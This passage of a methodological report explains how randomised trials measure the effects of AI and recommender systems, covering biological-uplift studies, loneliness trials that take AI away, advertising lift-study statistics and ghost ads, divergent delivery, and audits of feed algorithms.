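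The difficulty of the task matters as much as the number of people. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. Three of the five with AI finished on their first attempt, compared with one of the five without. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large in AI's favour about a quarter of the time. The paper recommends a task that almost nobody in the control group can finish, because AI cannot help people finish a task they would finish anyway. But a task can also be too hard, as in Active Site's trial, where nearly everyone failed and there was little to compare. The paper also proposes dividing the work into segments and letting people attempt each one even if they failed the one before, which would help whether the task is too easy or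 too hard.

An inconclusive trial can still be useful. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. After they learned the results and saw each other's forecasts, their estimates of biological risk moved much closer together, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

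### Why a written test gave a different answer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect with many of the same models. Novices worked on biology problems at a computer, for up to 13 hours on the longest problems. Those with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87).

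A written test shows whether someone can obtain a correct answer, while the laboratory trial shows whether they can carry it out. Suppose AI raises the share of novices with a correct plan from 15% to 60%, and one in ten people with a correct plan has the practical skill to complete it. Completion then rises from 1.5% to 6%. Both increases are fourfold, but the gap falls from 45 percentage points to 4.5, and a trial of 153 people would probably miss a gap that small. If the people who needed AI to find the plan are also worse at noticing mistakes, completion rises less than fourfold.

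*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) analysed the participants' transcripts and found that the models often gave incorrect advice, so practical skill was not the only obstacle. Test questions written by experts supply context that a novice in a laboratory has to work out alone, so a model can answer the questions well and still mislead the novice.

The fourfold figure is also less certain than its interval suggests. Ten people did most of the written tasks, alternating between working with and without AI in a fixed pattern rather than at random. Another 47 did the programming tasks. Everyone knew whether they had AI, and Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that some of the control group used it elsewhere, which would have made the effect look smaller. The models alone often outperformed the novices using them, so people with more practice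 at using AI might have gained more.

### Results for newer models

Both studies tested models from 2025. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models' advice has since become more accurate, so the laboratory result may no longer hold.

In an Amazon trial of a model the company had not yet released, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) asked people with limited scientific training to write plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks (*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*). Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones involved the model. By criteria the team set in advance, the model gave material help only in the radiological domain. Like the test of novices at a computer, this study measured people's written work rather than their ability to carry it out.

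The trial also had an avoidable weakness. One group wrote a plan without the model on the first day and revised it with the model on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so any improvement might have come from the extra day. Having the control group return for a second day would have separated the two effects.

Anthropic ran two uplift trials for Claude Mythos Preview, one of them on virology protocols. *Section 2*, an online summary of the results, reports an average of 4.3 critical failures per participant with Mythos Preview and 6.6 with Opus 4.6. Nobody produced a complete protocol with either model. The comparison suggests that the newer model helped more, but it doesn't show how much the model helped beyond what a search engine would provide.

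Claude Mythos 5.1 was released in September. The human evidence in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model consists of experts' ratings and an exercise in which all five teams had AI. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift score of 2 out of 4, which means it saves an expert meaningful time. Seven of the nine participants in the exercise thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but they were guessing how they would have done without it. Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment. Omitting them is a reasonable way to save money, but it leaves the size of the effect unknown.

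None of this newer work repeats the laboratory trial, which cost $1.9 million and took more than a year for a team of four. The trial's co-author at METR proposes running such trials about every six months to check the cheaper tests that companies use in between. Adding another model to a trial is relatively easy once the participants are there.

### Taking AI away

Most people who might join a trial already use AI, so researchers can also study its effects by removing it. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. They randomly assigned 306 to go without AI assistants for 14 days and 319 for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 services, and the team checked participants' ChatGPT accounts for messages sent from other devices.

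Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the 14-day group than in the one-day group (p = 0.03). That difference would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of loneliness to about the 46th. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference was 0.16 standard deviations (p = 0.02). The 14-day group also saw more people in person, but the team detected no effect on emotional state, wider psychological well-being or time spent working.

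These participants mostly used AI for practical tasks, and only 3.2% of the conversations the team collected concerned relationships or personal reflection. Some of those without AI said they asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead. If such exchanges explain the result, AI made people lonelier by giving good answers to questions they would otherwise have asked someone else. Checking the content of those answers could not detect this harm, because it comes from the missed conversations.

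The evidence is only suggestive. Neither p-value is close to the guidelines' threshold of 0.005. The team chose the sample size to detect an effect of 0.3 standard deviations, and when a trial finds a much smaller effect than it was designed to detect, the estimate is often exaggerated. Participants also knew which group they were in when they rated their own loneliness.

Dropout was also uneven. In the 14-day group, 85.9% finished the final survey, compared with 74.3% of the one-day group, perhaps because the first group could earn $80 for staying off AI and the second only $5.71. For dropout to have produced the result, people who left the one-day group would have to have been about 0.4 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed, with no such gap in the 14-day group. That is possible but would be a large difference. This calculation treats the estimate as if it came from the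 final survey alone. The team also reweighted the data for dropout and got similar results.

Taking AI away from people measures the effect of having it at all, including the time it takes up and the habits it creates. It cannot isolate the effect of any particular output, because people lose every output at once. It also doesn't show what their lives would have been like if they had never used AI, or what would happen if their friends gave it up too. Friends who had all given it up might have more time for each other, or might be tired of answering questions.

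A trial can also add AI use, as a check on trials that remove it. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) registers a French trial that encourages some people to have daily personal conversations with AI for 28 days. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes what appears to be the same trial, with more than 12,000 adults, and reports that the conversations may leave people lonelier. This result points in the same direction as that of the experiment that removed AI, even though that experiment removed mostly practical use.

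To learn which outputs matter, researchers have to vary the outputs while everyone keeps access. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different types of conversation for four weeks. They detected no significant effects of the assigned conditions on loneliness or the other outcomes. A provider worried about Zhao and colleagues' result could test a more specific change, such as a chatbot that sometimes suggests asking a friend.

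### Whom the volunteers represent

Random assignment makes the groups in a trial similar to each other, but not to everyone else. Zhao and colleagues accepted only people willing to give up AI for $40 a week, which excluded anyone who valued it at more than that. Active Site's participants were mostly undergraduates, and half were in biological fields. Unlike criminals, they could ask AI for help without hiding what they were doing, but they may also have been less determined.

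Researchers can reweight their results to match the wider population's age or experience with AI, but they can't adjust for a trait they didn't measure. The provider of the advice assistant can do better by randomly assigning versions among all its users as it releases the new one. It would still depend on volunteers to answer the survey about regret, so it should compare the people who answer with those who don't.

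### Randomising people to a suspected harm

The usual ethical condition for a trial is equipoise, meaning uncertainty among experts about which treatment is better. A trial of two versions can meet this condition even if some people suspect one is harmful, provided the possible harm is limited and participants agree to the risk.

The guidelines call for ethics board review and informed consent that covers the AI's role and the recording of conversations. They also recommend checking that participants understood the terms, and offering AI to the control group afterwards. Consent can conflict with blinding, because people who know that researchers suspect the AI of causing loneliness may start to notice it in themselves. A reasonable compromise is to tell everyone all the foreseeable risks but not which version they have.

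To test dangerous capabilities, researchers can replace the harmful task with a safe one that requires similar skills. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that the materials must stay safe even if a novice makes a mistake. Publishing the results carries a separate risk because they might help someone with bad intentions. Active Site asked an advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security to assess that risk and authorise publication. Two of the trial's funders each had a representative on the board, so the board was not fully independent of them.

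Someone outside the research team should monitor the results and be able to stop the trial. The plan has to include the stopping rule, because repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. Five evenly spaced checks at the usual 0.05 threshold raise it from 5% to about 14%. The advice assistant's provider might accept that risk when checking for serious harm, but require the full year of data before claiming a benefit. A filter like the one in the UK advice trial can also block the most dangerous messages, although the trial then measures the effect of the filtered assistant.

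Teenagers and people in crisis are the hardest cases. Trials often exclude them for their own protection, but they still use the product, so its effects on them remain unknown. A provider can study them more safely by keeping the existing assistant as the control and randomly giving some users an extra safeguard, such as an earlier referral to a counsellor. The provider should expect the safeguard to help but watch for signs that it doesn't, since a clumsy referral could make someone stop asking for help.

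## Detecting small effects with the methods of advertising lift studies

A trial of a few hundred people can detect a large effect, but a new version of the advice assistant may change the outcome for only one advice-seeker in 500. Advertisers have the same problem. Showing an online advert usually costs less than two cents, so a campaign can pay for itself even if it persuades only one viewer in several thousand. People's purchases vary for many other reasons, and the people who see an advert differ from those who don't. Advertisers call the average effect of a campaign its lift, and they measure it with a lift study, a randomised trial in which the control group isn't shown the campaign's adverts.

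### Why a million people may not be enough

*The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (Lewis and Rao, 2015) analysed 25 large advertising trials by American retailers and brokerages. Although most of the trials reached millions of customers, the median confidence interval for return on investment (the profit after subtracting the cost of the adverts, as a percentage of that cost) was more than 100 percentage points wide. With an interval that wide, an advertiser whose best estimate was a 20% profit couldn't rule out a 30% loss or a 70% profit.

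An earlier draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), explains why, using an example campaign built from the retailers' median figures. The adverts cost 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit, so a 25% return requires an extra 35 cents of sales per person. People spend $7 on average during the campaign, but the standard deviation is $75, because most people buy nothing and a few spend a lot.

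The number of people a trial needs in each group is roughly

n ≈ 16 × variance ÷ δ²

where δ (delta) is the effect to detect and the variance is the square of the standard deviation. This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. The 16 comes from the standard error of the difference between two group averages, which is √(2 × variance ÷ n). For an 80% chance of detection, the effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors, and 2 × 2.8² is almost 16.

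For this campaign, n is 16 × 75² ÷ 0.35², or about 735,000 people per group. A trial of that size could show only that the adverts affected sales. The retailer needs 28 cents of extra sales to cover the cost of the adverts, so to show that the campaign made a profit, the trial has to distinguish 35 cents from 28. That 7-cent difference is a fifth of 35 cents, so the required sample is 25 times as large, or about 18 million people per group. Only three of the 25 real trials could reliably distinguish a 50% return from breaking even. Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products.

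### The sample size for the advice assistant

For a yes-or-no outcome such as regret, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of people with the outcome, averaged over the two groups. Suppose the provider wants to detect a rise in regret from 2.0% to 2.2%. Then p is 0.021, δ is 0.002, and

n ≈ 16 × 0.021 × 0.979 ÷ 0.002² ≈ 82,000

advice-seekers per group. The assistant has a million advice-seekers, so the provider can find 164,000. But the confidence interval would still extend about 0.14 percentage points either side of the estimate. If regret turned out to be exactly equal in the two groups, the new version could still be causing 1,400 additional regrets per million people.

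A trial needs more people to detect a rare harm. Suppose the new version doubles the rate of a serious injury from 1 to 2 in 10,000. The formula gives about 240,000 people per group, and the assistant has barely enough advice-seekers for that. For any doubling of a rare harm, the formula reduces to 24 divided by the original rate, so the trial must be large enough to produce about 24 cases in one group and 48 in the other, however rare the harm is. If the original rate were 1 in 100,000, the trial would need 2.4 million advice-seekers per group, more than the assistant has.

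### Last-click credit

Since conclusive trials are so large, advertisers often rely on the records they already have. A common rule is last-click credit, which attributes each sale to the last advert the customer clicked. Suppose 1,000 people search for a shop by name and click its advert at the top of the results, and 100 of them buy something. Without the advert, 99 of those buyers would have clicked the free link below it and bought the same things. Last-click credit attributes all 100 sales to the advert, although its lift is only one sale.

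*Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Blake, Nosko and Tadelis, 2015) reports a series of large experiments at eBay, which paid search engines to display links to its site. The returns were a fraction of non-experimental estimates. Adverts on searches for eBay's own name had no measurable short-term benefit, presumably because people who type "eBay" into a search engine already intend to visit the site. On other searches, the adverts influenced new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on frequent customers whom the adverts did not influence, so the average return was negative.

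Last-click credit can also miss real effects, because an advert may persuade someone who never clicks it. A platform paid by this rule earns most by finding people who are about to buy anyway.

Counting the regrets that users blame on the AI, as the grader in *Who's in Charge?* does, has the same faults. So does counting the users who thank the assistant for getting them a job.

### Observational estimates tested against trials

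Another shortcut is to compare people who saw an advert with people who didn't. Lewis and Rao quote the president of comScore, an audience-measurement company, who called this method "straightforward" and used it to report a 300% improvement. But the two groups differ for at least three reasons, according to *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018). People who spend more time online see more adverts and buy more online. Platforms show adverts to the people they expect to buy. And whether an advert appears depends on how much rival advertisers bid to reach the same person.

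Even slight differences of this kind can cause an error much larger than the effect of an advert. In an example from Lewis and Rao's draft, an advert costs half a cent to show and each extra sale earns $30, so the advert breaks even if it persuades one viewer in 6,000. If viewers were already ten percentage points more likely to buy than other people, the comparison would be wrong by 600 times the advert's effect. Lewis and Rao call this very modest targeting, but ten points is a lot for a product that few people buy. If 5% of other people bought the product and 5.5% of viewers would have bought it without the advert, the error would still be 30 times the effect.

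Analysts try to remove such differences by adjusting for what they know about each person. To test whether this works, Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues tried to estimate the effects in 15 Facebook trials without using the control groups, as an advertiser that had not run a trial would have to. In half of the trials, every method they tried was wrong by a factor of about three. Most of the errors overstated the adverts' effects, but some understated them.

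Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2022), in *Close Enough?*, repeated the exercise with 663 trials and more than 5,000 facts about each user, including past purchases and Facebook's own predictions of who would respond. The first method they used, matching, groups people by how likely they were to see the advert, then compares viewers with non-viewers in each group. The second, double machine learning, predicts who will see the advert and who will buy, then measures the relationship between the errors in the two predictions. The table shows the median percentage by which the adverts appeared to raise each kind of outcome among people who saw them.

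| Outcome | Randomised trial | Double machine learning | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a product page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding a product to the basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The newer method did better, but it still overstated the effect on final steps nearly fivefold. Both methods were more accurate when fewer of the targeted people had seen the advert, which left more non-viewers to compare with the viewers. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods. Facebook holds an auction each time it has space for an advert, and it doesn't keep a full record of what determined the result.

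An AI provider that estimates effects from its logs has one advantage over Facebook, because users often describe their circumstances in the conversation. But Facebook's data also looked detailed enough to give accurate estimates until researchers compared those estimates with the results of trials. The provider should make the same comparison on a few of its own releases before it relies on estimates from adjusted logs for the rest.

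### Dilution

The figure of 82,000 assumes that the provider analyses only people who ask for advice. Suppose it compares everyone assigned to each version instead. Nine in ten users never ask the assistant about a major decision, so the choice of version doesn't affect them, but 2.0% of them also regret a decision within the year. Across all users, regret rises only from 2.0% to 2.02%, and the trial needs

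n ≈ 16 × 0.0201 × 0.9799 ÷ 0.0002² ≈ 7.9 million

users per group. That is almost 16 million people, and the assistant has 10 million users.

This loss of precision is called dilution. If only a tenth of the people in a trial can be affected, the average effect is a tenth as large, and the required sample is about 100 times as large. The loss comes from chance variation among the unaffected people, so it nearly disappears when they can't have the outcome being measured. If the provider asked only about decisions on which people had consulted the assistant, it would need about 840,000 users per group, including 84,000 advice-seekers.

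Rescaling the result does not make the effect easier to detect. Dividing 0.02 percentage points by one-tenth recovers the true effect of 0.2 points on advice-seekers, but it also multiplies the uncertainty by ten. Facebook rescales its lift studies this way and loses much less precision, because it includes only people for whom the advert entered at least one auction. In the median trial that Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer studied, 77% of the test group saw the advert.

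### Ghost ads

It would be better to compare people who saw the advert with people in the control group who would have seen it. These people are hard to identify because nobody in the control group saw the advert. Advertisers used to solve this by buying the same space for a charity's advert and showing that to the control group. Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016), in *Ghost Ads*, explain why this no longer works. Modern platforms learn who responds to each advert. If the treatment advert is for designer shoes and the control advert is for rescuing sea turtles, the platform will show the first to people who like fashion and the second to people who like nature. The two groups would buy different numbers of shoes even if neither advert had any effect. The advertiser or the platform also has to pay for the charity's advertising space.

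Ghost ads avoid both problems:

1. The platform randomly assigns each user to the treatment group or the control group.
2. When there is space for an advert on a control user's page, the platform holds its auction without the shoe advert and shows the winner.
3. The platform also simulates the auction with the shoe advert included. If the shoe advert would have won, the platform logs a "ghost ad", which the user never sees.
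4. The analyst compares treatment users who saw the shoe advert with control users who have at least one ghost ad, and counts only what each person bought after the first one.

Researchers can use only the first advert or ghost ad to select people for the comparison. Once someone has seen the shoe advert, they may visit the shop's website, and the platform may respond by showing them more shoe adverts. A control user with the same tastes hasn't seen the advert and so hasn't been prompted to visit. People who saw ten adverts would therefore be different kinds of people from those who had ten ghost ads.

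Websites sometimes reject the advert the platform chose, so some control users with ghost ads would never have seen the real advert. To correct for this, Johnson and colleagues run the same simulation in both groups and compare everyone it flags, whether or not they saw the advert. They then divide the difference between the groups by the share of flagged treatment users who saw it.

They tested this with an online sports retailer that was advertising to people who had recently looked at its products. Many of them would have bought something anyway, so simply comparing people who saw the adverts with people who didn't would have been especially misleading. In two weeks the system flagged about 566,000 people, 70% of them in the treatment group. The adverts raised the number of purchases by 12% and revenue by 10.8%. Flagged people in the treatment and control groups had spent similar amounts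 before they were first flagged, which is good evidence that the system selected the same kinds of people in both groups. Analysing everyone in the trial would have given estimates with 5.9 to 16.4 times the variance, so it would have needed that many times as many people for the same precision.

The provider of the advice assistant could do something similar by running the same classifier on users' messages in both groups, flagging each person's first request for advice on a major decision, and following up only with flagged people. The classifier should judge the request before the assistant answers, because a new version that asks more probing questions may turn more casual chats into conversations about major decisions. A classifier that read the whole conversation would then flag different kinds of people in the two groups.

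If the new version also volunteers advice, flagging requests will not be enough. The provider would have to run the new version in the background on control users' messages and log when it would have offered advice, without showing those users the reply. Either way, the two versions have to behave alike until the first flag. If the new version is also friendlier about recipes, for example, more of its users might come to trust it with decisions about their marriages, and the flagged users in the two groups would no longer be comparable.

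### Divergent delivery

Advertisers also run A/B tests, which compare two adverts and have no group that sees neither. The platform randomly decides which advert each person is eligible to see, but its targeting software then chooses who in each group sees that advert. *Where A-B Testing Goes Wrong* (Braun and Schwartz, 2024) shows how this can spoil the comparison. In its example, a landscaper tests an advert about beautiful gardens against one about saving water. The platform shows each advert to the people it expects to like it, so the two audiences differ, which is called divergent delivery.

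It can even reverse the result, as these invented numbers show.

| Advert | Enquiries from nature lovers | Enquiries from decorating fans | Who saw it | Enquiries overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beautiful gardens | 4% | 2% | 10% nature lovers, 90% decorating fans | 2.2% |
| Saving water | 3% | 1% | 90% nature lovers, 10% decorating fans | 2.8% |

A landscaper's advert about beautiful gardens works better than one about saving water, both on nature lovers and on other people. But the advert about saving water appears more effective overall because the platform showed it mostly to nature lovers, who respond more to either advert. The landscaper can't correct for this because the platform doesn't reveal how it classifies people.

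Burtch, Moakler and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing and Minimizing Divergent Delivery in Meta Advertising Experiments*, measured how common the problem is on Meta's platforms. They compared the groups in each test on 86 characteristics, and counted a difference as meaningful if it exceeded 0.2 standard deviations. In 181,890 A/B tests, 22% of the differences were that large, compared with only 0.16% in 3,204 lift studies. Lift studies avoid the problem because the platform targets the same advert in the same way in both groups, and withholds it from the control group only at the last moment.

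Burtch and colleagues, most of whom work for Meta, argue that divergent delivery is intentional and useful, because an advertiser choosing between two adverts wants to know how each will perform with the targeting it will actually receive. That is a fair defence for that purpose, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which message is more persuasive. The researchers also report that giving both adverts identical settings, including where they appear, can greatly reduce divergent delivery. They found no imbalance in the tests that met their strictest conditions, but only about 20 tests did.

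An AI provider can run into the same problem if software decides who sees the feature being tested. Suppose the assistant invites some users to talk through a big decision, and the provider tests two wordings of the invitation. If a model sends each wording to the users it expects to accept, the people who see the first wording will differ from those who see the second. The provider can avoid this by comparing everyone who was eligible for each wording, although including people who never saw an invitation dilutes the effect. It can also choose whom to invite before assigning the wordings at random. To measure the effect of releasing the wording and the targeting together, it should compare everyone who was eligible.

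### Where chatbots differ from adverts

Advertisers like to keep the control group small because each person in it may be a lost sale. In the median Facebook trial, the control group contained only 10% of users. A provider that suspects a new version is harmful should instead give that version to the smaller group. A trial with about 45,000 advice-seekers on the new version and 460,000 on the old one is as precise as a trial with 82,000 on each, but it exposes only slightly more than half as many people to the suspected harm.

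An advertiser can also make an effect easier to detect by showing each person more adverts. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so doubling the effect cuts the sample to a quarter. Johnson and colleagues calculate that the sports retailer could have learned as much for $5,000 as it did for $30,500 by spending twice as much per person on only 6% of the eligible people. A safety evaluator can't ethically double the dose of advice it suspects is harmful, but it can double the dose of a safeguard it expects to help.

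The most important difference is that advertisers have a reliable record of the outcome. A retailer can put a small piece of code on its order confirmation page to record purchases by people in both groups, whether or not they clicked an advert. An AI provider has no comparable record of whether a user has resigned, divorced or gone to hospital. It usually has to ask, and many people won't answer. If one in five replies, the provider has to contact 820,000 advice-seekers to hear from 164,000.

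Like uneven dropout, uneven replies can create a false effect. Suppose regret is 2.0% under both versions and half of the people without regrets answer the survey. Among people with regrets, 50% of those who used the old version answer, compared with 55% of those who used the new one, perhaps because the new version encouraged them to talk about their feelings. The survey will then show regret of 2.0% under the old version and 2.2% under the new one. The trial was designed to detect a difference of this size, and a larger sample would only make the false result look more certain.

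For an effect this small, the provider needs an outcome that is recorded in the same way for both groups, such as hospital admissions or employment. Users would have to agree to let the provider link these records to their accounts, and the provider should ask them before assigning the versions, so that the version a person receives can't influence whether they agree. Where no such records exist, a smaller trial that follows up nearly everyone is more trustworthy than a huge survey that most people ignore, but it can detect only larger effects.

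## Auditing a deployed system that adapts to its users

The provider of the advice assistant can assign versions at random and keep each one fixed for a year. People outside a company usually can't do either, and many deployed systems never stay fixed. A recommender system, the software that chooses which posts or videos appear in someone's feed, learns from what each user watches, likes and skips. Two people who open the same app therefore see different things, and what each sees may change by the next month. An audit is a structured examination of such a system after release, from outside or with the operator's data.

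Most audits of feeds measure what people see. The auditor collects posts, labels each one as hostile, false or partisan, and compares the totals. Such an audit might show that a feed doubles the number of hostile posts users see, but not whether those users became more hostile. To find that out, someone has to change what some users see and then measure the effect on them.

### What each kind of audit can identify

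| Design | Access it needs | What it identifies | Does it measure effects on people? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted test accounts | An ordinary sign-up page | How the feed responds to a chosen pattern of behaviour | No |
| Donated user data | Users' consent | What real users saw | Not without a comparison |
| Paying users to change a setting | Users' consent, and a setting the platform offers | The effect of the platform's own feed compared with its alternative | Yes |
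| A browser tool that re-ranks the live feed | Users' consent, and software on their computers | The effect of a ranking that the researchers design | Yes |
| An experiment run with the platform | The company's cooperation | The effect of almost any change to the system | Yes, if someone follows up the users |

Researchers can audit such a system using accounts run by simple programs, often called sock puppets. One account might watch every dieting video to the end while an otherwise identical account skips them all. The difference between the two feeds is the system's response to that behaviour, but this method can't measure how the videos affect people because no person is watching them.

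Donated data come from real users, who export their histories or install a browser extension that copies their feeds. What these users saw depends on their own choices as well as on the system, so the auditor needs a way to separate the two influences.

### What Twitter's ranking added

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two sets of tweets for each of 806 users of Twitter, now called X, who were recruited in February 2023. A browser extension copied the first ten tweets chosen by Twitter's engagement-based ranking, which favoured tweets the person would probably like, repost, reply to or linger on. The team also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

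The tweets the ranking chose expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), and more partisanship and more hostility towards the other political side (by 0.24 each). Participants also felt worse about the other side after reading them, by 0.17 standard deviations. Yet when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, participants did not prefer the political tweets the ranking had chosen. The team then built a third list from the tweets each person valued most. It contained less anger and hostility, but possibly more tweets that agreed with the reader's own views.

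Most of these results describe content. The questions about feelings measure an effect on users, but only their reaction to a single tweet moments after reading it, and nobody checked whether that reaction lasted. The newest-first list is also an imperfect baseline, because users may have found some of the accounts they follow through the ranking. If so, the audit understates the ranking's cumulative effect.

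### Three experiments on users

During the 2020 US election, academics and Meta tested how Facebook and Instagram feeds affected users. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved some consenting users to a newest-first feed for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. But there was no significant change in how far apart they were on issues, how they felt about the other party, or what they knew about politics. In a companion experiment, removing reshared posts from the feeds of 23,000 Facebook users also had no detectable effect on their opinions (Princeton School of Public and International Affairs, 2023).

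Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, asked 1,256 American users of X to install a browser extension that could reorder their feeds as they loaded, without needing the platform's permission. A language model scored each political post for eight signs of hostility to opponents or to democracy, such as support for political violence, and marked posts that showed at least four. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension moved these posts far down some people's feeds and inserted extra ones into others'. Control groups kept their normal feeds.

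Participants rated their warmth towards the other party from 0 to 100. Warmth rose by 2.1 points among those who saw fewer hostile posts (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 4.1) and fell by 2.5 points among those who saw more (0.2 to 4.8). Piccardi and colleagues compare these changes with about three years of the long-term rise in hostility between American parties. Participants' anger and sadness also changed while they were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards. The team detected no change in likes, reposts or time spent on X.

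The third experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), used two feeds that X already let its users choose between, one algorithmic and one newest-first. The researchers paid 4,965 Americans to use a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks in 2023. They recorded which feed each person had used before, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

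| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calls the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows at least one conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The last row suggests why. The algorithm showed people more conservative posts, and some of them began to follow conservative activists. Posts from those accounts still appear in a newest-first feed after the algorithm is switched off.

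### Why the findings differ

The Meta experiment measured only what happens when people leave an algorithmic feed. Its result agrees with the right-hand column of the table, but neither is evidence that the algorithm had no effect when people first joined, because removing it may not undo the effects it has already had. The trial that took AI assistants away from regular users has the same limit. Gauthier and colleagues' explanation is not certain, because the people who began on the newest-first feed had chosen it and may have been easier to influence for reasons the team did not record.

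The experiments also changed different things. A newest-first feed changes many kinds of content at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook, for example, it reduced incivility but increased untrustworthy news. Piccardi and colleagues changed only one kind of content, which may be why they found an effect on feelings towards the other party when the other two experiments did not. The size of the change can't be the whole explanation, since feelings moved about as far when people saw 23% more hostile posts as when they saw 91% fewer. Both confidence intervals in the Piccardi study come close to zero, so the true effects may be much smaller than the estimates.

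Meta's algorithm also changed during the experiment. From around the start of November 2020, the company made 63 temporary "break glass" changes to reduce untrustworthy election news on Facebook, according to University College Dublin. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* shows that these changes cut the misinformation that reached the control group. The experiment therefore partly compared a newest-first feed with a version of the algorithm that showed less misinformation than usual, and its results may not apply to the ordinary version.

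The academics had negotiated strong terms. Moody College of Communication's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* explains that Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or practical reasons and could not censor findings. But according to Courthouse News, the study's independent observer said the researchers had not widely discussed the emergency changes, while Meta said it had been open about them. Such agreements should also require the company to give researchers a dated log of every change to the system.

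All three experiments changed the feeds of a small share of users. They can't show what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, because people who write posts would also adapt to the new ranking (interference).

### The sleep reminder that kept people awake

A feed can adapt to the experiment itself. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied a bedtime campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers, as if talking to a friend, that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking of these videos between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. The boost stopped once a user had received one reminder, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos a typical user receives in a day.

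Luo and colleagues compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 users outside it. During the campaign week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boost, and overall use was 2.18% higher. Overall use stayed higher for about six weeks after the campaign, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week. The videos were friendly, brief and correct about the time, so they would have passed any content check.

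These are intention-to-treat figures, and only about 18.5% of the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. Dividing the effect by that 16.2-point gap implies that late-night use rose by more than 90% among people who received a reminder because of the boost. This exaggerates the change in their habits because the percentage is relative to average late-night use among all users. About a third of all users never opened the app at night that week, so the people who received reminders probably started from a higher level.

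Luo and colleagues explain the result in three steps:

1. Before the campaign, the recommender underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It showed them few, so it gained little evidence of its mistake.
2. The reminders put a celebrity in front of these users, and they responded.
3. The recommender updated its estimate of their tastes and began to choose videos that held their attention for longer.

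Over the next eight weeks, the share of gaming videos in the users' feeds was 3.9% higher than in the control group and the share of anime was 2.5% higher, while the share of videos about books fell 2.4%. The categories that gained most were generally those that already appeared often in the feeds of celebrity fans. Live broadcasts, which the feed's ranking did not control, gained no viewing time.

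The rise in use is better established than its cause. Users became slightly more likely to watch recommended videos of almost every kind, which suggests that the reminders did not work only as adverts for celebrity entertainment. This change could mean that the recommender had learned to match videos to users more closely, or that users had simply grown fonder of the app. The ranking also takes the time of day into account, so people who stayed up later might have received a different mix of videos even without any learning. The researchers expected the feeds of users with a moderate history of celebrity videos to change most. The estimates followed that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

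The platform could have tested the cause directly by sending the reminders to a third group of users while preventing the recommender from learning from their responses. If this group's late-night use returned to normal after the campaign while the first group's stayed high, the recommender's learning would be the likely reason for the difference.

The study measured time on the app, not sleep or well-being. It may also understate the effect on use, because the same recommender learns from all users and may have changed the control group's feeds too.

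### When a safety measure becomes training data

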